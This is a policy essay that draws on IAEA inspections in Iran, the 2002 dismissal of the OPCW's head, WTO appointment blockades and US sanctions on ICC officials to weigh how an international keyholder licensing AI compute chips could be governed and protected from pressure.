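*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil 2024) warns against copying the nuclear model uncritically, citing the Iranian nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018, and the chemical weapons cases of Syria and Russia. Wasil argues that the inspecting organizations cannot punish anyone, so enforcement depends on what the major powers want at the time. Russia protected Syria from tougher measures in the Security Council. When the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, no official OPCW investigation followed. Wasil expects any AI agreement to go through similar periods of defiance and thinks its designers should plan for the agreement to have a limited lifetime.

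IAEA inspectors were very good at checking what they could reach and sample, but much worse at finding what a government had hidden elsewhere. Their record therefore only partly supports the reply that detection worked and only enforcement failed. Wasil would accept much of that reply, since he considers verification valuable and does not reject an AI agency. North Korea in 1992 and Iraq in 2003 support the reply well. Syria supports it less, because Israel found the reactor before the IAEA did. The Agency also discovered Iraq's earlier weapons programme only after the 1991 war, although it had inspected the country's declared sites for years, and the United States, not the IAEA, announced in 2002 that North Korea had a uranium enrichment programme.

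For AI, even the first kind of work lacks tools. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA methods. The closest match to the agency's inventories of nuclear material would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre. She rated this as hardly feasible at present, because no central body can compel companies to hand over the lists. Even a perfect list would show only which chips a company had, not what it was training on them.

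Keys do address Wasil's main point about enforcement. If chips stop working without a fresh licence, refusing one takes effect without a Security Council vote. The politics that now surrounds sanctions would then move to the earlier decisions about setting criteria, inspecting and signing licences.

### Who would set the criteria, certify and sign

The governors have managed without a definition of non-compliance because they have considered only a handful of cases in decades. A keyholder would receive requests every week, so member states would have to agree on criteria in advance, as they did for the fuel bank, and leave decisions on individual requests to others. They would also need a rule for changing the criteria. A simple majority that ignores abstentions would be risky, since 17 of 35 governments could then rewrite the conditions for training AI models everywhere. The two-thirds majority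 that the IAEA requires for its budget would be a more sensible minimum.

Certifying that a request meets the criteria is a job for technical staff, but they would lose some of the protection that the IAEA's secretariat has. The secretariat can list "inconsistencies" in its reports and leave the Board to decide whether they amount to non-compliance. An inspector who declined to certify a training run would in effect be making the decision. Governments would therefore have more reason to use a right to reject individual inspectors, and the designers should limit that right, for example by allowing each state only a few objections a year.

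A suspect state gains from every delay at the IAEA, because nothing happens to it until the governors and then the Security Council agree. If chips stop by default when a licence runs out, delay would hurt even an innocent owner. Had North Korea's reactors needed operating licences lasting eighteen days, they would have come up for renewal about eighteen times between the declaration and the Board's finding. A keyholder would need a rule for the period before a case is decided, perhaps allowing short licences for work already under way and none for anything new.

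Either the Director General or the member states could sign to approve a run. A Director General who signs whatever the staff certify would act quickly, but under a statute like the IAEA's the Board would still control him, so a majority of governors could order him to refuse. If the states hold the keys, they can refuse a run that has passed every check or approve one that has failed. Publishing the staff's certificate before the states sign would not prevent this, but it would let everyone see when states had overridden the staff. Similarly, ElBaradei's finding was public from 7 March, before the United States invaded Iraq despite it.

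## Nuclear inspections in Iran, 2025 and 2026

The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025 but did not refer it to the Security Council until September 2026. In that time Israel and the United States, both members of the Agency, twice bombed nuclear sites that its inspectors were supposed to check, and Iran had kept the inspectors out of those sites ever since. The Agency has acknowledged that the attacks created "an unprecedented situation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

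### The finding and the first strikes

The dispute began with uranium traces that inspectors found at places Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful. On 31 May 2025 Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, reported to the Board that Iran had still not resolved the matter. Iran disputed his report in a note of 3 June, which the Agency sent to all members as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

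On 12 June, before any bombs fell, the Board found that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the Agency could not verify that Iran had kept all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Nineteen governments voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and eleven abstained.

The same day, Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors asked to see it immediately and Iran agreed, but Israel attacked the next morning and the visit never took place. Eight months later the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

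The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, and the Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June. The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Grossi replied that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

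### Partial access until February 2026

Iran let inspectors return to the Bushehr power plant at the end of August. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would work at all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Iran was to send a report on the bombed sites and the material in them, after which the two sides would discuss how to check it, but Iran never sent the report. UN sanctions on Iran returned later in September at the request of Britain, France and Germany.

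On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to report on the amount, form and location of Iran's enriched uranium. The vote was 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

Even then, some inspections continued. The June attacks had not affected 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities. By mid-February 2026 inspectors had visited each of these at least once, except for a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. They had not entered any of the eight facilities the Agency knew were damaged, or the new plant at Isfahan.

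On 6 February the Agency told Iran that it had seen regular traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. It asked to check the stock. Iran replied that the tunnels had come under illegal attack and that normal safeguards were "untenable".

Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February and advised on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the inspectors stopped work for a second time.

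### The war and the referral

Inspectors made only one visit in the next six months, to Bushehr on 1–3 June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 10 June the Board repeated its demands with 21 votes in favour, Newsday reported.

For a few weeks, diplomacy seemed likely to reopen the sites to inspectors. On 17 June Pezeshkian and Donald Trump signed a memorandum under which a final deal would decide what to do with the enriched uranium, for example diluting it in Iran under the Agency's supervision. A week later Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum over. These dates come from Grossi's report of 13 November, which the Iranian news site Tabnak obtained and published in Persian.

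The governments that proposed the referral in September argued that it was overdue, because the Board had already put off its duty to report non-compliance five times to give Iran a chance to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany. The same 35 governments had sat on the Board since the previous autumn, so the rise from 19 votes in favour in November to 23 in September reflected a loss of patience. China, Russia and Niger voted no both times.

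The referral achieved little in New York. The Council's sanctions committee for Iran had not met in the year since its revival because Russia and China considered it illegitimate, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Later in September, Russia and China vetoed another year of work by the experts meant to monitor the sanctions. They could not veto the Council's discussion of the referral, because that was a procedural question, and they lost the vote 11 to 2, the Iranian newspaper Kayhan reported. At the meeting, on 27 October, Grossi urged Iran to grant access immediately, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

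Three weeks later, on the day he addressed the Board, he wrote on X that "gradual, technical steps" by Iran could let inspectors return (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)). The four Western governments again demanded access to the bombed sites. According to JNS, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said on 29 November that the Agency could not demand inspections unless it first condemned the strikes.

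### What the Agency no longer knows

By November 2026, inspectors could verify only one site, Bushehr. They checked its inventory in September and October and prepared to monitor the transfer of used fuel to a new storage facility. The reactor there runs on Russian uranium enriched to about 4.5 per cent, so inspectors learned nothing from these visits about the material that worries other governments most.

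Before the first attacks, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, of which it had itself verified 432.9 kilograms. Arab News reported that France's ambassador to the UN said the stock was enough for about ten nuclear devices. Iran would first have to enrich it further, to around 90 per cent for a standard weapon, but most of the enrichment work is already done at 60 per cent.

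Inspectors normally keep track of such a stock by maintaining continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is and what has happened to it. They measure the material once, seal the containers and install cameras. If the seals are intact and the recordings complete at the next visit, they can rely on the earlier measurement. After a gap in the record, they know only what was there before the gap.

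The Agency's checks on the uranium at the bombed sites stopped in June 2025. The Agency aims to detect within one month if a state diverts enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, but by the time of Grossi's November report, it had been unable to check the stock for seventeen months. He wrote that the Agency was "not able to conclude" that there had been no diversion. This does not mean that Iran has diverted anything, as Tabnak correctly noted in its introduction to the report. The Agency cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has now, in what form or where.

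If the inspectors returned, they would have to find and measure the uranium again. Any shortfall could mean that the bombing had destroyed or buried some of it, or that someone had taken it away, and it might be impossible to prove which. The inspectors would also not know how many centrifuges Iran had for enriching uranium, because Iran closed the workshops that make and assemble them to inspectors in February 2021, more than four years before the war.

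### Two accounts of the same facts

Iran blames the suspension of inspections on those who bombed the sites. Its ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible was "blaming the victim" (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). He had told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible" (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). The Iranian news agency ABNA also describes a fear that the United States can see the inspectors' information and could use it to choose new targets.

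Iranian officials and media also accuse Grossi personally. Tehran Times' *Grossi's toxic legacy* (2026) claims that his reporting helped create the conditions for the June 2025 war and that he wanted Western support for his campaign to become UN Secretary-General.

On 3 February 2026 Grossi wrote to Iran that it could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats", but offered to take its concerns into account when arranging visits. The Western governments say that safeguards are mandatory. In November they told the Board that Grossi had said no technical reason prevented access to the damaged sites. An American diplomat, Jennifer Locetta, pointed out in the Security Council that the Agency's inspectors had worked throughout the war in Ukraine.

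Iran's legal case is weak. Its safeguards agreement remains in force as long as Iran belongs to the NPT, and Iran has not left. The traffic the Agency saw at the Isfahan tunnels also strongly suggests that inspectors could have reached at least the entrance in early 2026.

But Iran's fear is reasonable. It had let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged facilities before the second war began, and this did not protect the facilities. In the spring of 2026 an attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, which inspectors had visited several times. The comparison with Ukraine does not answer this objection, because Ukraine wants the inspectors there and does not suspect them of helping Russia find targets.

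There is much less evidence for the accusations against Grossi. The Board voted one day before Israel attacked, but a campaign on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare. Israel could use the resolution as a justification even if Grossi had not planned it that way. On the first day of the war, he told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and cited resolutions in which the Agency's members declared that such attacks violate international law. Iran wants him to go further and condemn the attackers.

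Confidential reports have leaked. Reuters had seen the report of 13 November by the same day (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026), and Tabnak published a version in Iran. There is no comparable evidence that Grossi gave secret information about Iranian sites to Israel or the United States. ABNA mentions speculation that he is an Israeli spy, but the only support it offers is that his position suited Israel.

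### Who may enter Vienna

In September 2026 Eslami could not attend the Agency's annual General Conference because Austria, which hosts the Agency's headquarters, did not give him a visa. Neither side disputes this or that the United States was involved. Tehran Times quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, as saying that Eslami was under sanctions and had asked for a waiver, "and it was denied". The US ambassador in Vienna, Preston Wells Griffith, confirmed that Austria had requested an exemption and that the United States had objected.

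Whether Austria broke the law is disputed. Najafi argued that its headquarters agreement with the Agency obliges it to admit the representatives of all member states, and his Russian colleague, Mikhail Ulyanov, said Austria had "grossly violated" its duties. The answer depends largely on whether the UN sanctions on Iran validly returned in 2025. If they did, Austria had to apply the travel ban, because obligations under the UN Charter override those under other treaties. Russia, China and Iran say the sanctions did not validly return, so in their view there was no ban to apply.

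Iran still had Najafi in Vienna to represent it. A panel of keyholders that had to meet in one city to sign approvals would be more vulnerable, since the host country could block a decision by refusing visas to enough of the signers. Letting them sign from their own countries would avoid this.

### Brundage on the limits of access

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* while the bombing was still under way. He argues that an “IAEA for AI” would need access to large data centres and the chip supply chain, and enough credibility for nearly everyone to accept its findings. He thinks the real IAEA largely had both in Iran, and that this did not prevent a war.

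He nevertheless supports the idea. Like Belfield, he expects chips to be easier to track than nuclear equipment, and he thinks a shared, audited minimum of safety rules could give competing countries some confidence that nobody was abandoning caution altogether. But the auditors could not decide what to do about a government that rejected the rules or a danger the rules did not cover.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can see large-scale enrichment but can't easily see whether a government has decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had. In AI, the ten largest data centres might be easy to monitor and the next thousand very hard. It might be harder still to tell whether a company had switched off an important safety feature to speed up its research. There could also be much less time to respond. The 2015 nuclear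 deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, but Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours or less.

His conclusion is right, but Iran is a less clear test of it than he suggests. The Agency did not have full access in June 2025. Iran had shut it out of the centrifuge workshops for four years and no longer allowed the wider inspections it had once accepted. Iran had also disputed the Director General's findings before the war. Brundage himself thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived. The case therefore shows that partial access under a broken deal did not prevent an attack, but not how much better full access would have done.

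Keys would help with part of the problem, because a keyholder could withhold the next licence. If rival governments trusted this to work, they would have less reason to bomb a data centre. But a licence that lasts eighteen days would not stop a dangerous change that takes an afternoon, and a chip that only counts cycles would not detect that someone had removed a safety feature.

### A register that attackers could use

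Satellites can already find most of the world's largest AI clusters, but a keyholder would also know from licence requests which cluster was training the most advanced model and roughly when it would finish. A government planning an attack would want to know this more than anything else about the clusters.

Nobody would need to leak this information if the keyholder reported to its members as the IAEA does. On 27 February 2026 Grossi told the Board in a report that Iran stored its most highly enriched uranium in the Isfahan tunnels. As a Board member, the United States was entitled to read the report, and it attacked Iran the next day. There is no evidence that the report influenced the choice of targets, and American intelligence probably knew about the tunnels already. Still, Iran was legally obliged to provide information to an organization whose members included the two countries that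 were bombing it.

This is a serious objection to sending every government the data from each inspected data centre, which would otherwise be a good way to protect the staff from pressure. A compromise would be to tell all members the total amount of computation the keyholder had approved in each country, but keep addresses and the details of training runs within a small inspection team. The people who sign licences need only the chips' identity numbers and the team's certificate. Other governments would then have to take more of the inspectors' work on trust.

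### When one side rejects the keyholder

Grossi could hardly have satisfied both sides. Iran's condition for inspections is that the Agency condemn the United States and Israel. Washington would probably treat a condemnation as proof of bias, while Tehran says the lack of one already proves bias. Better conduct by the secretariat would not solve this, because the two governments disagree about what neutrality requires after one member has bombed another.

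During such a deadlock, the IAEA can keep reporting that it does not know, but a keyholder would have to either renew the licences or let them expire. Suppose a country's data centres came under attack and the inspectors left for their own safety, as IAEA inspectors left Iran in June 2025. If chips stopped working when their licences were not renewed, the attacker could shut down undamaged data centres across the country by making it too dangerous to inspect them. If licences renewed automatically in wartime, a government could keep inspectors out for years by pointing to a threat, which is what the Western governments accuse Iran of doing.

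The least bad rule is probably to fall back to limited use, so that hospitals, banks and other approved services keep their computing power while large new training runs wait for the inspectors to return. Even this would favour an attacker whose data centres were safe from retaliation, because its training runs could continue. The keyholder could also suspend the attacker's licences for large runs, but it would then have to decide who had started the war.

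## The removal of the chemical weapons agency's head in 2002

On 22 April 2002 the member states of the OPCW dismissed its first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, with immediate effect. The United States had campaigned for his removal for about three months. The vote changed only the official in charge, and governments could similarly replace a keyholder for AI compute while leaving the keys unchanged.

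Bustani had led the OPCW since 1997. In May 2000 the members renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early and with American support. His second term was due to end on 12 May 2005, and the Chemical Weapons Convention did not allow a third.

### The charges and Bustani's answer

In January 2002 American diplomats asked Brazil to recall Bustani, and Brazil refused. On 18 February the diplomats told two members of his office that he had to leave within 30 days to avoid damage to his reputation. Ten days later they asked him directly to resign. He declined and offered talks instead.

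The public US complaints about Bustani were mainly about his management. A State Department paper listed about thirty, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002). The department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, cited financial mismanagement, demoralised staff and ill-considered initiatives. The organization was plainly in trouble, carrying out only 55 per cent of the inspections it had planned for the year. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports a more serious US accusation, that Bustani had threatened punitive inspections of industrial sites in five countries that had complained to him. A US official told Brugger that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his deputy, the Australian John Gee.

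Bustani blamed the missing inspections on a lack of money. In letters to foreign ministers, which he circulated in OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), he wrote that auditors had found no mismanagement. He said the members had set the budget too low and that some, including the United States, had not paid their dues.

He thought the real reason for his removal was his independence. He had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country, and he told a Brazilian newspaper that the Americans were not used to having their companies inspected. He said that soon after his election, one government had tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report. He had also been trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have opened the country to his inspectors in the year before the American invasion.

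Iraq was at least part of the United States' quarrel with Bustani. In its paper, the State Department objected that he had offered his inspectors to the UN teams responsible for Iraq even though member states were against it. An unnamed department official called the idea that Iraq was the motive "silly", and the objection does not prove that the United States removed him to clear the way for a war.

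The management complaints had some basis too. Trevor Findlay, then head of a research centre on verification in London, thought the OPCW's management and transparency needed much improvement, though he also called the American effort "ham fisted" and blamed unpaid American dues for part of the trouble. Douglas Scott, the president of a Canadian group that followed disarmament treaties, found no legal ground for dismissal in any of the thirty complaints. He attributed about a quarter of them to the inadequate budget.

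### How a third of the members removed him

The United States first went to the Executive Council, the body of 41 member states that supervises the secretariat. In March, 17 members voted for a motion of no confidence calling on Bustani to resign, 5 voted against, 18 abstained and one was absent. Council decisions on matters of substance need the votes of two-thirds of all members, under an article of the convention that Stanič (2004) cites in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The motion therefore needed 28 votes, and abstaining had the same effect as voting no.

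The Council could not have dismissed him anyway, so the United States asked for a special session of the Conference, in which all 145 members could vote. The necessary third of the members agreed to hold one. Governments had little time to study the case. The United States explained the agenda in letters dated 18 and 19 April, which the secretariat circulated as OPCW's *Explanatory Memoranda Regarding Items Three and Four of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), and the session opened on 21 April.

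To dismiss Bustani, the Conference needed two-thirds of the members "present and voting", and an abstention does not count as a vote. On 2 April he warned the foreign ministers of countries outside the Council that abstaining would help to remove him, and that a government that wanted him to stay had to vote no. Forty-three governments still abstained. Forty-eight voted to dismiss him, including India and many European countries, and seven voted against: Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia.

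The two rules would have produced opposite results from the same votes:

| Vote | For, against, abstaining | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of yes and no votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, March | 17, 5, 18 | Fails (28 needed) | Passes (15 needed) |
| Conference, April | 48, 7, 43 | Fails (97 needed) | Passes (37 needed) |

The 48 governments that voted to remove Bustani made up 87 per cent of those voting yes or no but only a third of the membership. His supporters needed 25 votes to save him, so 18 of the 43 governments that abstained would have had to join the seven that voted no.

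Abstaining probably appealed to governments that disliked the dismissal but did not want to offend Washington or endanger the OPCW's budget. The United States paid 22 per cent of that budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that American diplomats had made "implicit threats" to withhold the rest of that year's money if Bustani stayed. Bustani said the threat was made openly. After the vote, a US official indicated that the government would speed up payment of its arrears. Brazilian newspapers also alleged that the United States had offered to pay other countries' dues in return for votes, which the State Department denied. It is impossible to tell how many votes the money changed.

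Gee, the deputy whom Bustani had tried to remove, became acting head. In July the Conference appointed Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina by acclamation, according to a US statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

The American ambassador to the OPCW had meanwhile explained how his government saw the Director-General's job. *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley* (Mahley, 2002) compares the member states to shareholders, the Council to a board of directors, and the Director-General to a chief executive who "serves at their pleasure". Mahley told the Conference that the Director-General should show energy and creativity but not "push the boundaries" on controversial issues.

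### What the tribunal decided

Bustani sued the OPCW before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a court in Geneva that hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The tribunal ruled for him in July 2003 in *Judgment No. 2232*.

The OPCW argued first that the judges had no jurisdiction. Its rules gave the right of appeal to "staff members", and it said the Director-General could not be one because staff members work under him. The judges disagreed. The convention bars both the Director-General and his staff from taking instructions from governments, so the judges held that Bustani was an international civil servant with the same right to a hearing as his subordinates.

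The OPCW also argued that its highest body had taken a political decision, which a staff tribunal could not review. The judges replied that ending one person's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the reasons for it are political. They excused Bustani from trying the internal appeals procedure first, because the appeals council was set up under his own authority and his successor would have made the final decision.

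The judges accepted that the members had called the special session correctly and that the Conference had broad powers, but they found the stated reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague" because the decision mentioned only a lack of confidence. They argued mainly that the independence of international civil servants protects the organization as well as the individual, and that a fixed term helps secure it. If governments could end the term whenever they liked, officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the official had been able to defend himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the American charges only before the governments that were about to vote on them.

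The judges set the dismissal aside. They awarded him his salary up to May 2005, less whatever the OPCW had paid him when he left, plus 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros for costs. He had asked for a million euros for moral injury, which he planned to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. He did not ask for his job back, which Pfirter had by then held for almost a year.

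The OPCW had to pay these sums, not the government that had organized the dismissal. If the money came from the regular budget, the American share of the 50,000 euros was about 11,000 euros.

Some lawyers think the tribunal went too far. The subtitle of *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* (2004), "Constitutionalism in Disguise?", reflects a suspicion that the judges treated a highly political act as an ordinary staff dispute without admitting it, and so put a legal limit on the organization's supreme political body though no treaty had told them to. The abstract of another commentary, *Casenote*, also points out that the head of an organization is more than an employee.

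This description is fair. Governments choose a director-general partly for political reasons, and judges who mostly deal with pay and promotions have no special insight into whether those governments can still work with him. But the judges asked that a dismissal be based on a specific fault and follow a proper hearing, without ordering anyone to trust Bustani. A court can check both requirements without taking sides in the politics.

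A more practical weakness is that the judgment came almost fifteen months after the vote. If Bustani had held a signing key, his successors would have used it throughout that time, and compensation would not have undone any approval they gave.

### Refusing a new term

Bustani told the Conference that no head of an international organization had ever been dismissed mid-term. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* notes that clashes between a member state and a director-general tend to die down, or end when the state withdraws or the official fails to win reappointment.

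Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General from 1992 to 1996, is the best-known victim of this method. Fourteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to give him a second term, but the United States vetoed it. The Council chose Kofi Annan a few weeks later. No government had broken a contract, so Boutros-Ghali had no claim to compensation like Bustani's.

In 2005 the United States tried and failed to deny ElBaradei a third term as head of the IAEA. After a dispute with him over Iraq, it argued that the heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two terms. It had no veto on the agency's Board, so it needed about a third of the governors to block him. It couldn't find enough governors or a rival candidate. In June it gave up, and the Board reappointed him by consensus.

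The United States also shut down the appeals court of the World Trade Organization (WTO) by blocking appointments to it. The court, called the Appellate Body, had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal against a trade ruling. Members served four-year terms and could be reappointed once, but each appointment needed a consensus of all WTO governments, so any government could block it. In 2016 the United States refused to reappoint Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean, because it disagreed with rulings in which he had taken part. From 2017 it blocked all appointments to vacant seats. American officials complained that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines.

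Two of the last three members finished their terms on 10 December 2019, and after that the Appellate Body could not take new appeals. The last one left in November 2020. The seats were apparently still empty in 2026.

Something very similar could happen to a group of keyholders. If three of seven must sign, blocking an approval should take five refusals. The United States waited for the terms of the seven to run out, without persuading any of them to refuse anything.

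The WTO's default rule made the vacancy more damaging. A country that loses a case can still appeal, and because nobody can hear the appeal, the ruling does not become binding. The European Union, China and others created a substitute appeals system in 2020, but it covers only disputes between governments that have joined it. Owners of AI chips could not create a similar substitute if the chips accepted only the original keyholders' signatures.

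### Grossi and the next job

An official who does not need reappointment may still want a different post. Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi for UN Secretary-General on 26 November 2025, while he headed the IAEA (Malay Mail, *More than a secretary, less than a general*, 2026). To win, he needed nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members. Those five governments were divided over Iran, and he had to report on Iran throughout his campaign.

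To limit such conflicts of interest, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in September 2025 under which serving officials who run for the post temporarily leave their UN jobs, according to Vologodskaya. *End the UNSC control on picking the next UN chief*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, says instead that they are asked to resign. The IAEA is a separate organization with its own Board, and Grossi was still presenting reports to that Board in November 2026.

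The Security Council tests candidates in secret polls, in which members mark each name "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". The permanent members sometimes use ballots of a different colour to show whether a veto is likely. In a poll on 16 October, two permanent members discouraged Grossi, according to Arab News' *Why the world is still waiting for its next UN secretary-general*. On 5 November he came second, with nine votes in favour. By 30 November he had seven votes in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members, as Wagenheim (2026) reported in *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls*.

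His 13 November report on Iran came between the last two of these polls, but the ballots do not record voters' reasons. Many governments also wanted a woman in the post for the first time.

Grossi faced an Iranian accusation that he wrote his reports to win Western support. Three permanent members opposed him, and at least one of them must have been the United States, Britain or France, since the only other permanent members are Russia and China. If he was trying to please all the Western powers, he failed, though that does not show he never tried. An honest inspector would have faced the same suspicion, and Grossi could have been sure of avoiding it only by not running while he was judging a dispute between the voters.

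A candidate may be tempted to become timid more than to favour one side. The Lowy Institute's *Asking "who will be the next UN Secretary-General" is the wrong question* argues that the process rewards whoever "frightens nobody". It mentions Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana, who received many "discourage" votes after describing Israel's actions in Gaza as genocide. A keyholder with similar ambitions would have reason to avoid refusals that would upset a permanent member, and could do so quietly by approving doubtful requests.

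### No successor in December 2026

Ten polls had produced no winner by the start of December. In the tenth, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). The Lowy Institute names the United States and Russia as the likely opponents. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes in favour, and only one permanent member opposed her.

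António Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December, and the UN Charter has no rule for a vacancy. The office has never been vacant at the end of a term. In 1950, after the Soviet Union vetoed Trygve Lie's reappointment, the General Assembly extended his term, and the Soviet Union called the extension illegal. In 1961, U Thant became acting Secretary-General after Dag Hammarskjöld died in office.

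In 2026 the United States reportedly ruled out extending Guterres's term. After the tenth poll, the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, said that without a consensus the Council would have to consider "some type of caretaker or interim options". In The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026), former UN official Daniel Safran-Hon said that the UN's daily work could continue without a Secretary-General, but that nobody could make senior appointments or handle the budget.

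A late compromise is still possible, and Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group thinks it more likely than a vacancy, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. But the delay gives the permanent members power over whoever wins, since each can demand something in return for ending it. The deadline adds less pressure than it might because five new elected members join the Council on 1 January, and the candidates will then have to win over a partly different group of voters.

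For a keyholder, the same gap could be much more harmful. If the chips stop running when nobody signs, a single government with a veto over the appointment could shut down large training runs everywhere by rejecting every candidate.

### Better rules for a keyholder's tenure

One of the trailing candidates, Ivonne Baki, proposed that the next Secretary-General serve a single five-year term, so that he or she could make hard decisions without worrying about re-election. A single term would remove the leverage that the United States used against Boutros-Ghali and tried to use against ElBaradei. It would not have protected Bustani, who was already in his last permitted term. His opponents could not threaten to block his reappointment, so they had to dismiss him.

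A single term also makes the next job more important, because every keyholder will need one. A keyholder's contract could therefore forbid working for any government or seeking another international post for several years afterwards, with a pension to compensate. Some ambitious diplomats would not apply under those conditions. That loss would matter less for an office that mainly applies published criteria than for the UN, which needs a leader whom presidents will listen to.

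Short terms also make appointments more frequent, which gives governments more chances to block them. The European Central Bank's rules are a better model in this respect. Members of its Executive Board serve a single eight-year term, and only the European Union's Court of Justice can remove them early, for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job.

The ILO tribunal called for removal only for cause, and the head should get a hearing before being dismissed. But the OPCW argued that an organization cannot function if its members have lost confidence in its head, and a head can do the job badly without committing misconduct. The treaty could address this by listing repeated failure to apply the criteria, or to decide requests on time, as grounds for removal. Governments might still vote at the end, but removal should require two-thirds of all members, so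 that abstentions no longer make dismissal easier.

The rules would also have to cover whether an accused keyholder can still sign during the weeks of the investigation. If an accusation suspends the right to sign, any government can block a signature by accusing the keyholder. If it doesn't, a corrupt keyholder can keep approving runs until the verdict. The obvious compromise is to give the key to a stand-in until then.

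But the choice of stand-in is political too. At the OPCW, the post passed to the deputy whose attempted removal had angered Washington. Governments that prefer the deputy have a reason to get rid of the head. If the old head instead stays until governments agree on a successor, his supporters have a reason to delay. The WTO's Appellate Body had let departing members finish their cases. This became one of the American complaints because WTO members had not written that power into the treaty.

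A vacancy would be harder to exploit if nobody knew who would fill it. Member states could approve a list of, say, twenty qualified people before the first keys are issued, and a public lottery would pick a replacement from it whenever a seat became empty. A government could still refuse to renew the list, but with staggered terms and a long enough list, it would have to keep refusing for many years before too few people were left to sign.

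## United States sanctions on International Criminal Court officials

A government that cannot dismiss an international official may still be able to punish them personally. By December 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the eighteen judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) and four current or former members of its prosecution staff. The Court, which sits in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It has 125 member states, and the United States has never joined.

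### From one prosecutor to the whole Court

The dispute began over Afghanistan. In March 2020 the Court's appeals judges allowed the prosecutor to investigate alleged crimes there by the Taliban, Afghan forces and American personnel. President Donald Trump responded on 11 June with an order that blocked the assets of people involved with the Court and banned them from entering the United States, according to JURIST's *Open Society files complaint challenging Trump sanctions on ICC prosecutors* (2020). In September his government applied the order to the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her senior colleagues. President Joe Biden revoked it in April 2021.

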